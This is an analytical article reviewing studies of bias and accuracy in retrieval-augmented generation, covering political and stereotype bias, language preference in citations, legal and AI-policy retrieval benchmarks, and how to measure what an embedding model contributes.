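Llama 405B and Mistral were equally liberal without documents, but to offset this, Llama 405B needed an almost neutral embedding model and Mistral needed a strongly conservative one. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to how sensitive each model is to the documents it receives, and suggest that larger models follow them more closely.

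Gemma 27B is the exception to the reverse skew, since its answers were balanced when it was paired with an embedding model that still leaned liberal. This exception means little because Gemma's answers changed little with the documents, and when a line is nearly flat, a tiny error in its height moves the point where it crosses zero far along the axis. The older Qwen 2 7B had such a strong political lean and such low sensitivity to the documents that no embedding model in the experiment could balance it.

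The table also shows a weakness in the equation. For Llama 405B, an embedder bias of 0.04 balanced a generator bias of −0.81. With any sensitivity between 0 and 1, the noise term then has to be between 0.77 and 0.81, about as large as the generator bias and opposite in sign. An offset this large is systematic. Giving the generator any political text seems to displace its default answer. The prompts may have contributed, because the one with a document told the generator to choose "based on the CONTEXT", an instruction that the one without a document couldn't include. The straight line describes well what happened when the embedding model changed, but a generator's bias without documents is a poor predictor of the line's intercept.

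The makeup of the corpus also affects bias in the answers. Kim and colleagues built small, evenly split collections (176 documents about men and 176 about women, and 1,282 on each political side) and then changed the proportions. With Llama 405B, answer bias changed linearly with corpus bias for both the original and the balancing embedding model. The balancing model still roughly balanced the answers after small changes to the corpus, but not after large ones. The relation was no longer linear with an embedding model that they had pushed far past the balancing point.

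In these experiments, the generator received only one document per question, while most real systems supply several. The political scores are also rough. GPT-4o-mini, a language model, classified each document's political leaning. On a small test set, its labels matched those of human judges 60% of the time, though the humans agreed with one another only 64% of the time.

### Does retrieval make stereotypes worse?

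Two studies of social stereotypes seem to contradict each other. Zhang, Zhou and Bollegala (2025), in *Evaluating the Effect of Retrieval Augmentation on Social Biases*, report that retrieval often amplifies bias. Parihar and Cheng (2026), in *Evaluating Social Bias in RAG Systems*, report that it mostly reduces it. They did very different things:

| | Zhang and colleagues | Parihar and Cheng |
|---|---|---|
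| Corpus | 66,695 single sentences from datasets about bias | 250-word passages from Wikipedia and ordinary web pages |
| Documents per question | 10 in the main tests | 5 |
| Retrievers | Two embedding models and BM25 | One embedding model |
| Main task | Multiple-choice questions about people | Filling a blank with a stereotyped or an anti-stereotyped word |

A typical question from the first study describes a man and a woman who were late for a board meeting and asks who the secretary was. The right answer is "unknown", and a generator that picks the woman is relying on a stereotype. The corpus consists of sentences such as "women don't know how to drive" and their opposites. Zhang and colleagues searched the stereotyped sentences alone, the anti-stereotyped sentences alone, and both together. A positive bias score means the answers favor the groups with more social advantage.

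The paper's main table gives 20 results for questions with no stated answer, covering five generators and four kinds of bias (gender, age, race and religion). With only stereotyped sentences to retrieve, the bias score rose in 17 of the 20. For GPT-3.5, race bias rose from 10.0 to 25.0, but age bias fell from 41.8 to 32.6. With the full, mixed collection, the score rose in nine, fell in eight and didn't change in three. The paper's summary that stereotyped documents amplify all types of bias is therefore too strong, and the results for the full collection don't show a general increase in bias.

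Parihar and Cheng measured how much more probable the stereotyped word was than the alternative, as a difference in log probability, and recorded 0 where the alternative was more probable. For Llama 3 8B, the average score was 2.72 without retrieval, 2.33 with Wikipedia passages and 2.31 with web pages. If the logarithms are natural, a score of 2.72 means the stereotyped word is about 15 times as likely as the alternative, and 2.33 means it is about 10 times as likely. The score fell for nine of ten kinds of bias and rose for socioeconomic status.

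With a second generator, Mistral 7B, the score on the same sentences rose slightly, from 1.41 to 1.47 and 1.56, but it fell on a separate test of how the model describes different groups. The main result also depends on the prompt. When Parihar and Cheng prompted Llama 3 to reason step by step before answering, retrieval raised the score from 2.77 to 3.41 with Wikipedia passages and 3.53 with web pages.

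It is unclear why the score fell in the simple case. The passages may have contained evidence against the stereotypes. But a thousand words of loosely related text could also have lowered the generator's confidence in either word. That alone can lower the score, because the score ignores cases where the anti-stereotyped word is more probable. Adding random passages of the same length would show which explanation is right.

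The studies are compatible once we account for their corpora. A generator that already leans one way will lean further if the retrieved documents are more stereotyped than its default answers, and less if the documents are less stereotyped. Zhang and colleagues show what can happen when the corpus is full of stereotypes, which is a realistic worry when searching some web forums but not most company files. Parihar and Cheng used text much closer to what ordinary systems search, so their results are a better guide to those systems. But their two small generators gave conflicting results on the main test, which can't support a general claim that retrieval reduces bias.

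### What the retriever contributed

Parihar and Cheng used a single embedding model throughout, so their study doesn't show what a different one would have done. Zhang and colleagues' headline result isn't about embeddings either, but they also compared retrievers on gender questions, using the full collection. The first row of the table gives the share of retrieved sentences that were stereotyped, and the other rows give the bias score.

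| | No retrieval | OpenAI text-embedding-ada-002 | Contriever | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotyped sentences | – | 48.6% | 59.1% | 46.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 5.2 | 11.3 | 9.8 | 17.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 5.7 | 6.8 | 10.2 | 9.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, instruction-tuned | 10.0 | 15.4 | 15.9 | 16.3 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 3.8 | 0.6 | 5.2 | 7.4 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, instruction-tuned | −2.4 | −3.1 | −1.6 | −0.2 |

Changing from OpenAI's model to Contriever raised the share of stereotyped sentences by about ten points. Four of the five scores rose by 0.4 to 4.7, and the score for GPT-3.5 fell. So the choice of embedding model affected the answers, but the effect varied.

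BM25 returned the fewest stereotyped sentences, yet it gave the highest score for four of the five generators (for the last of those four, the highest score was also the closest to zero). This shouldn't happen if only the share of stereotyped documents mattered. Some sentences probably influence the generator more than others. BM25 picks sentences that repeat the question's words, and a sentence about secretaries may affect an answer about a secretary more than a general remark about women would. An audit that only counts how many retrieved documents lean each way would have ranked these retrievers in the wrong order.

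### Preferences that belong to the generator

Some skews in an answer would appear with any embedding model. The clearest evidence concerns language. The Swiss court summaries showed that an embedding model can rank a document lower because of its language, but a generator can also make less use of a retrieved document because of its language.

Ki, Carpuat and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Nepotism*, tested this with English questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Each question came with a few relevant documents. A strong language model wrote a short report that cited them, and the researchers kept 792 sentences whose citations passed two checks. They then gave each sentence and its documents to another generator and recorded whether it predicted the right document number. In the key comparison, they translated only the document that the sentence should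 cite.

All six generators were less accurate after the translation. Llama 3.3 70B cited the right document 85.9% of the time when it was in English, 77.4% in French and 67.3% in Swahili. For Aya 23 8B, which doesn't officially support Swahili, accuracy fell from 60.0% to 22.4%.

Embedding similarity doesn't account for this. Ki and colleagues embedded the questions and documents with LaBSE, the translation-matching model from Baidya's comparison. English questions had an average similarity of 0.579 with the English documents and between 0.577 and 0.589 with the translated ones. Those scores would have given a retriever almost no basis for favoring English.

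Part of the effect may come from lack of ability rather than preference, because a generator that reads Swahili badly will miss the right document. The researchers also report that generators sometimes choose a document for its language over its relevance, based on a test with one relevant and one irrelevant document. The loss in accuracy was usually small. When both documents were in English, Llama 3.3 70B cited the relevant one 97.4% of the time. When the relevant one was in another language, the rate was between 92.6% and 96.1%. For Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy rose slightly when the relevant document was in Korean, Russian or Swahili.

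Lack of ability can't explain the results in *Where's Waldo?* (Ki, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave eight generators two Wikipedia articles on the same subject, one in English and one in French, Chinese, Japanese, Korean or Bengali, and changed only the language of the question. In some tests, the English article lacked the fact needed to answer. In others, the researchers had altered the English article to contradict the other one. For example, in the Japanese article on the businessman Shintaro Tsuji, he speaks against war on TV Tokyo, while in the altered English article he does so on Nippon TV. The researchers kept only questions that a generator got wrong without the articles, so that it couldn't answer from memory.

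When the English article lacked the fact, the larger commercial models found it in the non-English article almost equally often whether the question was in English or in that article's language. When the articles disagreed, the answers followed the language of the question. The generators gave the non-English article's version an average of 55.7 percentage points more often when the question was in that article's language. The gap was just as wide in the other direction when the researchers swapped which article held the altered fact, and it nearly vanished for most models when both articles agreed.

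The researchers supplied both articles every time, so the embedding model had no part in this. They also checked whether each generator cited the article closer to the question in that generator's own vectors. Of 30 correlations, five were significant, and the largest was 0.27. Further training on such conflicts cut the gap for Llama 3.1 8B from 63.0 points to 1.5, with no change to retrieval.

In a real system, retrieval and generation can reinforce each other. For questions in languages other than English, LaBSE gave higher scores to documents in the question's language (about 0.65, against 0.57 to 0.60 for English ones). A Korean speaker would then be more likely to retrieve the Korean account, and also more likely to get it as the answer if both were retrieved. Anyone who looked only at the answers and blamed the embedding model would be partly right, but replacing that model could change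 the answers very little.

### Longer contexts and repeated searches

Generators can now read far more text at once, but a longer list of documents chosen by the same embedding model can have the same skew as a short one. When Kim and colleagues picked a document at random from the top three or top eight, favoring higher-scoring ones, the embedder bias barely changed, because most of the top eight leaned the same way as the first. The embedding model doesn't matter if the whole corpus fits in the prompt, since there is nothing to select. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered every LIMIT question when given all 46 documents, but most corpora are much too large for this.

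Retrieving more documents helped somewhat in the stereotype tests. Zhang and colleagues varied the number of retrieved sentences from 3 to 30. The bias score rose sharply with the first few and began to fall after five or more, especially for the larger Qwen model. They suggest that sentences further down the list have less effect because they are less relevant. If so, the top few documents, which the embedding model selects, still have most of the influence on the answer.

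The order of the documents also matters. In Ki and colleagues' citation test, accuracy was generally lowest for documents in the middle of the prompt, and the disadvantage of languages other than English was largest there. If a system orders documents by similarity, the embedding model therefore influences where they appear in the prompt as well as which ones are retrieved, and a retrieved document placed in the middle may go unused.

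More evidence doesn't necessarily settle a conflict between sources either. In a smaller test with 100 questions, *Where's Waldo?* added four web pages to the two articles, two in English and two in the other language. GPT-5.5, the newest generator tested, gave the non-English article's version 84.9% of the time when asked in that language and 16.8% of the time when asked in English.

Agents are harder to judge. An agent here is a generator that writes its own search queries, reads the results and decides whether to search again. An invented example shows why this could weaken a retrieval bias. Suppose each search finds a formal document with probability 0.6 and an equally good informal one with probability 0.4. If searches succeed or fail independently, the chances after five searches are

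- formal: 1 − 0.4⁵ ≈ 0.99
- informal: 1 − 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.92

The gap shrinks from 20 points to 7.

It is optimistic to assume that the searches are independent, though. Rewording a query helps if the old wording caused the miss, but it helps much less if the problem is the document's stored vector, because every new query is compared with that same vector. This can happen when the answer is on the last page of a long contract and the vector mostly reflects the first page. If the informal document could be found in only 40% of cases, however the agent searched, five searches would widen the gap to 59 points, because the extra attempts would still raise the chance of finding the formal document.

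An agent will probably stop searching once it has a plausible answer, so if the first search returns only one side of a disputed matter, it may not notice that the other side is missing. The way an agent writes its queries also affects what it finds. One that always searches in English will tend to find English accounts, whatever the user's language. Agents also usually reason between searches, and in Parihar and Cheng's tests, reasoning was associated with more stereotyped answers when documents were present, although the model tested, Llama 3 8B, is small and now old.

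These are reasons to expect an effect in one direction or the other, but they are not measurements. Kim and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues, and Parihar and Cheng all gave the generator the results of a single search. Repeated search should reduce the embedding model's influence most when a document is easy to find with the right words and the agent has some sign that it should keep looking. If a document is hard to find with any wording, an agent could miss it just as a single search would, but answer with more confidence and cite more sources.

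## What the choice of embedding model does to legal and policy answers

Legal questions are hard for a RAG system because a document can closely match a question's wording and still be useless as a statement of the law. How much the embedding model matters depends partly on what makes a legal document relevant.

### Why similar wording is a poor guide to the law

In 1932 the House of Lords ruled on *Donoghue v Stevenson*, which began when May Donoghue fell ill after drinking ginger beer with a decomposed snail in it. Courts around the world still cite the case, but for points of law that, as Butler and Butler point out in *Legal RAG Bench* (2026), have nothing to do with snails, ginger beer or Ms Donoghue. A lawyer whose client was burned by a faulty heater may need the case even though descriptions of the two incidents share almost no words.

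Butler and Butler criticize a dataset in MTEB that pairs the facts of Indian Supreme Court cases with the cases that lawyers cited in them. Often nothing in the text connects the facts to the cited cases, so a good score on this dataset may mean little to a lawyer.

Embeddings can also fail to separate passages that are nearly identical in wording but differ in legal effect. Suppose a statute gives landlords 30 days to return a deposit, and an amendment cuts this to 14. The old and new versions differ by one number and would have almost the same embedding, but only one applies to a tenant who moved out last week.

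Whether a document on the right topic also answers the legal question depends on several other things:

- Jurisdiction: a statute from Ohio doesn't settle a dispute in Ontario, however similar the two places' rules are.
- Authority: a court only has to follow courts with authority over it, as *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) sets out.
- Date: a legislature can amend or repeal a statute, and a later court can overrule a decision.
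- Exceptions: a general rule may not apply to the person asking.

These features also vary by jurisdiction. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026) notes that some legal systems treat appeal court decisions as precedent, while others treat only certain kinds of ruling as binding, such as those of a constitutional court.

An embedding can encode some information about a document's state and year, since a document from Ohio will usually mention Ohio. But a similarity score combines everything into one number, so a very close match on topic can make up for the wrong state or year. A lawyer would treat the correct state and year as requirements.

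*CaseFacts* (2026), a benchmark for checking legal claims, shows that a similarity score reveals little about whether two texts agree. Contradictory claims from different cases, which often meant that one case had overruled the other, mostly scored between 0.70 and 0.95. Claims that agreed scored between 0.80 and 0.97, so a pair at 0.90 could either agree or conflict. Shared wording can also mislead. About 67% of the queries analyzed from *LegalPincite* (2026) had an irrelevant paragraph that shared more of the query's wording than the relevant one did.

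In one query from *CanLegalRAGBench* (Zhao, Taranukhin and colleagues, 2026), someone asks what happens to an ex-partner who keeps coming into their house after being told not to, even after police involvement. Two of the embedding models retrieved a murder case in which the police entered the accused's home without permission. Both the query and the case involve the police and an unwelcome entry into a home, but in the case the police are the intruders and the legal issue is different.

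### Three embedding models on criminal law

Butler and Butler measured how much the embedding model affects answers using the Criminal Charge Book, a reference work from the Judicial College of Victoria in Australia. They split it into 4,876 passages and wrote 100 questions based on randomly chosen passages. They tried to make each question impossible to answer without its passage, and worded it as differently from the passage as they could. They then combined three embedding models with two generators, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2, and kept the rest of the system the same.

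The table averages the results over the two generators. An answer is grounded if the retrieved passages support it, whether or not they are the right passages.

| Embedding model | Right passage retrieved | Correct answers | Grounded answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kanon 2 Embedder | 86.0% | 94.0% | 96.0% |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | 52.0% | 76.5% | 91.5% |
| Gemini Embedding 001 | 53.0% | 74.0% | 87.0% |

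Replacing OpenAI's model with Kanon 2, which is specialized for law, raised retrieval accuracy by 34 points and the correctness of answers by 17.5, about half as much. One reason for the smaller gain is that the generators often answered correctly without the right passage. With OpenAI's model, at least 24.5% of the answers were correct even though the system hadn't retrieved that passage, so the generator must have relied on other passages or on what it had learned in training.

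The choice of generator mattered much less than the choice of embedding model. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 82.3% of the questions correctly and GPT-5.2 answered 80.7%, a difference that could easily be chance. Butler and Butler conclude that the embedding model dominates the performance of legal RAG systems. This is too general, because they tested two strong generators of similar ability but three embedding models that differed a lot. Including a weak generator would probably have made the choice of generator look more important.

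They also divided the errors into three kinds. An answer that the retrieved passages don't support counts as a hallucination, even if it's correct. A supported but wrong answer counts as a retrieval error if the right passage was missing and as a reasoning error if it was there. Hallucinations made up 4.0% of answers with Kanon 2, 8.5% with OpenAI's model and 13.0% with Gemini's. Subtracting these from the shares of wrong answers leaves at least 2%, 15% and 13%, respectively, as retrieval or reasoning errors.

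Butler and Butler infer that poor retrieval triggers many hallucinations. Consistent with this, 97% of GPT-5.2's answers were grounded with Kanon 2, compared with 87% and 82% with the other two embedding models. But hallucination rates differed by 4.5 points between OpenAI's and Gemini's embedding models, even though the two found the right passage about equally often. Either something else about the retrieved passages also matters, or the difference is partly chance.

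The authors founded Isaacus, the company that sells Kanon 2 and sponsored the benchmark, so they have a financial interest in the result. They disclose this and have released their data and code, so anyone can rerun the test, but they chose the book, the questions and the competing models. The benchmark covers one area of law in one Australian state and doesn't include BM25.

### Legal retrieval tests from universities

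Zhao and colleagues, at the University of British Columbia, tested the same Kanon 2 model on Canadian case law. They had a language model write 532 questions in the style of lay people and legal professionals, and hired law students and a paralegal to answer them. The retrieval systems then searched 1,117 documents, made up of those the answers relied on and others picked at random. In the setups compared in the table, the dense retrievers all used chunks of up to 8,192 characters, and BM25 searched whole documents.

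| Retriever | MRR | Recall@10 | nDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Embedding 001 | 0.639 | 0.413 | 0.487 |
| EmbeddingGemma, with reranker | 0.598 | 0.419 | 0.458 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B, with reranker | 0.594 | 0.417 | 0.456 |
| Kanon 2, with reranker | 0.590 | 0.406 | 0.449 |
| BM25 | 0.245 | 0.193 | 0.163 |

The three reranked setups are directly comparable, and their scores are almost the same even though Isaacus made the reranker. Gemini Embedding 001, which led to the fewest correct answers in Butler and Butler's test, beat Kanon 2 on all three measures without a reranker. Kanon 2 did find more of the relevant documents in the top 25 (0.624 against 0.599). A system using Gemini Embedding 2 had the best overall result, an nDCG@10 of 0.521, but it searched several times, using a draft answer to improve each new search.

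Kanon 2's large lead on the Victorian questions didn't carry over to the Canadian ones. This doesn't prove that the lead was an artifact, because the Canadian questions usually have several relevant cases rather than one passage, and a Gemini model wrote them, which might favor Google's embedding models. The study also has commercial ties, since both Google and Isaacus gave the researchers free use of their models.

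Relevance is particularly hard to label in law because a lawyer can often support the same answer with different cases. Zhao and colleagues had experts check the documents retrieved for 30 questions, and the experts found that many counted as irrelevant were useful. Adding these to the labels raised nDCG substantially but barely changed the order of the systems. Official answer keys also have gaps. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026) compared a research system's answers on unemployment law in all 50 American states with a Department of Labor answer key. The key omitted many valid provisions, and correcting it raised the system's measured accuracy from 83% to 92%.

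*UK-PRBENCH* (Premasiri and Ranasinghe, 2026) used citations as labels but largely avoided the Donoghue problem. Each query is a paragraph in which a British judgment cites an earlier case, with the citation hidden, and the right answer is the exact paragraph cited, so the two paragraphs are likely to concern the same point of law. The strongest legal model, dinghy-law-4b-v1, and Qwen3-Embedding-4B, a general model of the same size, each ranked the right paragraph first for 40% of queries. The legal model was slightly ahead further down the list, with a recall@50 of 0.81 against 0.80.

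Training embedding models on British judgments helped some and hurt others. It raised how often the right paragraph ranked first from 29% to 54% for one general model, nomic-embed-text-v1.5, but cut it from 36% to 3% for the smallest Qwen3 model. Premasiri and Ranasinghe used the same training settings for every model, including very small batches, so the large drops may reflect those settings rather than anything about legal text. Plain BERT also did better after this training (42%) than Legal-BERT (30%), a version pretrained on legal documents.

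A Czech study had a similar result. For *Retrieving Semantically Similar Decisions under Noisy Institutional Labels* (2025), Novotna and Harasta pretrained a BERT model from scratch on more than 30,000 decisions of the Czech Constitutional Court. It scored 0.090 on nDCG@10, while OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, the general model that trailed Kanon 2 in Victoria, scored 0.190. But the court model had no contrastive training, so the result is better evidence about how it was trained than about whether legal text helps.

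The low scores partly reflect inconsistent labels. Novotna and Harasta counted two decisions as similar if court staff had given them the same keywords. Yet five decisions on one well-known issue, whether the right against self-incrimination protects suspects who refuse to give DNA samples, had keyword overlaps of only 0.11 to 0.33 with each other.

These tests suggest that a legal model can be the best choice, but the label "legal" doesn't guarantee it. The vendor Isaacus also influenced tests other than its own. Its staff wrote *The Massive Legal Embedding Benchmark (MLEB)* (Butler, Butler and Malec, 2025), and both the Canadian and the British researchers used the benchmark's rankings to help choose which models to test.

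### Better rankings without better answers

In March 2026, the same month as *Legal RAG Bench*, Mathur, Rittner and colleagues published *Retrieval Improvements Do Not Guarantee Better Answers*, which seems to reach the opposite conclusion. They built a system to answer questions about AI policy from AGORA, an archive of 947 laws, regulations and other policy documents divided into 7,893 segments.

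The retriever was ColBERTv2, a multi-vector model. Three versions of it received further contrastive training on AGORA, using negatives picked by a program, negatives labeled by people, or both.

| Retriever | MRR | Recall@5 | Recall@20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original ColBERTv2 | 0.642 | 0.220 | 0.585 |
| Program-picked negatives | 0.748 | 0.289 | 0.484 |
| Labeled negatives | 0.727 | 0.268 | 0.506 |
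| Both | 0.726 | 0.301 | 0.484 |

On 300 questions based on articles about AI policy, the small generator Mistral 7B had an answer accuracy of 0.605 with the original retriever, 0.580 with a retrained one, and 0.581 with no retrieval. When Mistral was also trained on people's preferences between answers, accuracy was again lower with the retrained retriever (0.559) than with the original (0.601).

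A drop of 0.025 on 300 questions could be chance, since each average has a standard error of up to about 0.028. It is safer to conclude that the extra training didn't improve the answers than that it harmed them.

The table suggests why. MRR depends only on how high the first relevant segment ranks, but the generator received the top 20 segments. The share of relevant segments that ranked in the top 20, which is the measure closest to what the generator received, fell from 58.5% with the original retriever to between 48% and 51% with the retrained versions. For a question with ten relevant segments, the generator would have received about one fewer.

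This explanation is uncertain because the retrieval test was small and somewhat unfair to the retrained versions. It used 50 queries, and people judged only the segments that the original ColBERTv2 had ranked in its top 50. The retrained versions got no credit for finding good segments outside that list, which Mathur and colleagues acknowledge favors the original. Some of the drop in recall@20 may therefore not be real, while MRR rose despite this disadvantage. The 50 queries were also different from the 300 questions used to score the answers.

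### Missing documents and wrong jurisdictions

Some of the system's wrong answers came from gaps in the archive. One question asked which section of the 2026 National Defense Authorization Act, a yearly American defense law, creates AI research institutes. AGORA didn't include that year's act. The retriever always returns 20 segments, even when none of them answers the question, so it returned segments from earlier acts, and the generator sometimes presented their provisions as the 2026 law.

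Another question was about what role the public sector should play in speeding up AI adoption in South Korea. The archive had nothing on this, and the retriever returned documents from the United States, Singapore, China and Australia. The generator then described their contents as South Korean policy. In similar cases, it correctly identified which country the documents came from, so the retriever wasn't the only cause of the error.

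The retriever also confused places even when their documents were available. For a question about Virginia's AI policies, one of its top results was a bill from West Virginia. Mathur and colleagues report that retraining reduced these errors but didn't eliminate them. They also found that stronger retrieval sometimes led to more confident false answers when the right document was missing. This is plausible, because last year's defense act is a more convincing substitute than an unrelated law, but they give only examples and don't count how often it happened.

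### How far the two results fit together

The two studies differ in almost every respect that could affect the outcome:

| | *Legal RAG Bench* | AGORA study |
|---|---|---|
| What changed | The whole embedding model | Further training of one retriever |
| Representation | One vector per passage | One vector per token |
| Generators | Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 | Mistral 7B |
| Was the answer in the corpus? | Always | Not always |
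| Retrieval and answers tested on the same questions? | Yes | No |

The results are compatible if answers improve only when the generator receives more of the text needed to answer the question. Kanon 2 supplied the right passage for a third more of the questions. Retraining ColBERTv2 moved the first relevant segment higher in the ranking but may have reduced how much relevant text reached the generator.

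Incomplete coverage would also weaken any effect. If only half of the Victorian questions had an answer in the corpus, and retrieval made no difference to the others, Kanon 2's gain of 17.5 points would have been about 9 points.

The AGORA study also shows why the embedding model's importance depends on which generators a test includes. GPT-5.4, answering from memory without web search, scored 0.777, far above Mistral 7B with any retriever. For questions about well-known public policies, a better generator could help more than a better retriever. This is less likely for a law firm's private files, which no generator was trained on.

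Zhao and colleagues' results fall between the two. When they gave the generators the documents that the experts had relied on, 58% to 63% of the claims in the answers matched the experts' answers. With documents from the systems' own searches, this fell to 42% to 49%. Using the systems' own searches lowered the match rate by about 14 to 16 points, although part of that drop may come from answers that relied on other valid cases. Even with the experts' documents, roughly four claims in ten had no support in the expert's answer, and changing the embedding model would not fix that.

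Better retrieval didn't always lead to more accurate answers within the Canadian study either. The best Qwen system ranked documents better for questions worded like a professional's than for those worded like a lay person's (nDCG@10 of 0.508 against 0.442), but it answered the professional questions slightly less accurately (0.414 against 0.435). Without reranking or repeated searches, every embedding model ranked documents better for the professional wording. This puts people without a lawyer at a disadvantage, though the two sets of questions also differ in what they ask.

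Nobody has run both experiments on the same system, so it is still unknown whether Kanon 2 would improve answers about AI policy or whether the AGORA result would hold with a stronger generator.

### Clauses from the wrong contract

Sometimes the text a system embeds doesn't contain the information needed to choose the right document. Reuter, Lingenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Retrieval in RAG Systems for Large Legal Datasets*, measured how often retrieved passages came from the wrong document. For questions about non-disclosure agreements, in a pool of 362 documents, this happened more than 95% of the time.

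One question was whether Evelozcity's non-disclosure agreement let the other party independently develop similar information. The retriever returned the heading of another company's agreement. Non-disclosure agreements consist largely of standard clauses, and a 500-character piece from the middle of one often doesn't name the company. Two such pieces may be identical, and any embedding model will then give them the same vector.

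Reuter and colleagues found the problem with several embedding models. To reduce it, they had a language model summarize each document in about 150 characters, then put that summary at the start of every piece of the document before embedding it. This roughly halved the rate of wrong documents and made it easier to find the right passage. Summaries designed with legal experts did no better overall. For the Evelozcity question, the system found the right agreement with the expert-designed summary but retrieved its opening boilerplate. With the simpler summary, it retrieved the clause that answered the question.

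*Policy Central* (Baker, Kuo and Pollas, 2026) describes a system that searches one American police department's rules for sections that conflict, such as different training requirements for the same officers. The system embeds 19,737 pieces of text with a model from Cohere and compares each piece with its nearest neighbors. In a test on known redundant and conflicting pairs, the top ten results included the other half of the pair 85% of the time for redundant pairs but only 57% of the time for conflicting ones. The figure for conflicts is based on just 14 pairs.

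Baker and colleagues tried five changes to the embeddings, including longer vectors, added titles and added context, but none improved the search for conflicts. They blame how the system split the text and the decision to index only the smallest pieces. A conflicting rule often shared a piece with unrelated requirements, which dominated that piece's vector.

They also argue that conflict is a logical relation that similarity can't capture. For example, one rule forbids narcotics officers from ever wearing a uniform off duty, and another requires a uniform on extra-duty jobs. Neither rule appeared in the other's top 20 results. They didn't test a second embedding model, which might have done better, but BM25 found about as many related pairs overall as the model they used.

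Simple processing faults can harm results as much as a poor model. The department also uses a slower method that compares sections without embeddings. At first, it lost 67 of 127 related pairs before they reached any model, because parts of split PDF files overwrote each other, short pieces were dropped and some batches were cut off. Fixing these faults raised the share of pairs it found from 26% to 35%.

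### Dependence on the model is not a lean

These studies show that legal and policy answers can depend on the embedding model, but not that any model consistently favors a party, a legal doctrine or a jurisdiction.

An accuracy score can't reveal this kind of bias because it is based only on the number of misses, not on which side they hurt. In the Victorian test, OpenAI's model failed to retrieve the right passage for 48 of the 100 questions. If most of those passages helped the defense, a defendant's lawyer would have good reason to object, but if they were evenly split between the two sides, the system would be unreliable without being biased. Butler and Butler don't report which side the missed passages helped, but someone could label their published passages and check.

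Differences between jurisdictions are also easy to misread. More than half of the documents in AGORA come from the US Congress, so even a retriever with no bias towards the United States will often return American law when it finds nothing on South Korea. In the Canadian study, the best EmbeddingGemma system had a recall@10 of 0.458 for questions from Ontario and 0.351 for those from British Columbia. For Gemini Embedding 2, the scores were much closer, at 0.475 and 0.445. The choice of model therefore seems to affect how well a system serves people in different provinces, but the questions also differ between provinces. The scores don't show that a model is biased towards Ontario's law when cases from either province would be relevant.

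No published study seems to have tested legal retrieval for bias by party, doctrine or jurisdiction. The closest, *Gender Biased Legal Case Retrieval System on Users' Decision Process* (2024), concerns gender. Other findings give some reason to suspect such bias. Word vectors trained on court opinions contain stereotypes, the language of a Swiss court summary can outweigh its content, and Tang and colleagues found that politically worded queries slightly shift which news articles a retriever returns. But none of those experiments tested whether a search for the law on evictions returns more cases that landlords won than an equally good search would, so the claim that an embedding model favors landlords is still a guess.

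## How to measure what an embedding model adds

If landlords win most of the eviction cases that a search tool returns, the embedding model may favor landlords, or landlords may have won most of the cases in the corpus. The wording of the queries could also be responsible. To measure what the embedding model adds, a test has to keep the corpus and queries fixed and change only the retriever. If the test evaluates generated answers, it has to keep the generator fixed too.

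Let B(m, C, Q) be a bias score for the documents that retriever m returns from corpus C for a set of queries Q. The score could be the average political lean of the top ten, for example. The effect of the embedding model is then

$$\text{effect} = B(m, C, Q) - B(r, C, Q)$$

where r is a reference retriever that searches the same corpus with the same queries. No reference is neutral in every sense, and the choice changes what the effect means:

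- If r picks at random among equally relevant documents, the effect shows how far the embedding model departs from the mix of documents available.
- If r is BM25, the effect shows how much more the embedding model leans than keyword matching does.
- If r is another embedding model, the effect shows how much the results would change if the developer switched.

An embedding model can be more biased than random selection but less biased than BM25, so the claim that it "adds bias" is incomplete without a stated baseline.

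### Why a count of retrieved documents is not enough

In *A Dataset Generation Method for Bias Evaluation in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhao, Efthymiou and colleagues searched 73,817 short biographies with gender-neutral questions such as "Name a person known for working as a judge". They used Kim and colleagues' bias score, which runs from −1 (only men) to 1 (only women). The corpus scored −0.491, while the top results from the embedding model GTE-base scored −0.800. A man ranked first for 198 of the 220 questions. The researchers conclude that the embedding model itself appears to favor men.

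The baseline should be the corpus score with each occupation weighted equally, as in the questions. The unweighted score is wrong for this purpose because politicians make up about a quarter of the biographies but only one of the 55 occupations in the questions. With equal weights, the corpus score is about −0.55. A retriever that picked a random person from the right occupation would get the same score on average, so about −0.25 is left to explain.

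The 220 questions also provide less evidence than 220 independent questions would, because they are four wordings of 55 questions. If all four wordings returned the same person, random picking would have a standard error of about 0.10, so the remaining −0.25 is probably not chance. It could still come from the biographies, however. If men's biographies tend to state the occupation more plainly, almost any retriever would rank them higher. The study tested only one embedding model and didn't include BM25, so its results can't separate the effect of the model from the effect of the biographies.

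Selection rates are a better measure than raw counts. Suppose 80 reports supporting a policy and 20 opposing it are equally relevant to a query, and the top ten results contain nine supporting reports and one opposing report. The retriever selected 11% of the supporting reports and 5% of the opposing ones. Had it returned eight and two, both rates would be 10%, even though supporting reports would still outnumber opposing ones four to one.

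### Evidence in English mistaken for a preference for English

Multilingual systems often retrieve many English documents, and researchers have often described this as a preference for English. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Multilingual RAG Systems with Debiased Language Preference-Guided Query Fusion*, argue that it happens mostly because the answers are in English documents. In their benchmark, English Wikipedia contained the passage labeled as correct for 73.29% of the questions. Japanese Wikipedia contained it for 1.40%, and the Wikipedias in the other five languages they list contained it for even fewer. The imbalance may partly reflect the labels, which come from a benchmark built on English Wikipedia, so a Korean article with the same answer might not be labeled.

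Translating Korean questions into English raised the share of questions with a correct passage in the top 50 results from 15.62% to 24.81%. The retriever may work better in English, but nearly all the labeled answers are in English, so the gain could also come from English queries being better at finding English passages.

Park and colleagues started from a raw score for how strongly a retriever favors each document language, given the language of the query. They then used ridge regression, which keeps its coefficients small, to predict this score from other factors:

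- the language's share of the retriever's top 50 results
- the size of the corpus in that language and the typical length of its passages
- the share of questions with a right passage in that language
- the share of questions about places or cultures associated with that language
- whether the query and the document are in the same language.

Their corrected measure of preference is the part of the score that the regression didn't predict. The raw scores correlated above 0.9 with the top-50 share, the availability of right passages and the share of culturally linked questions. After the correction, the correlations fell to between about 0.14 and 0.34.

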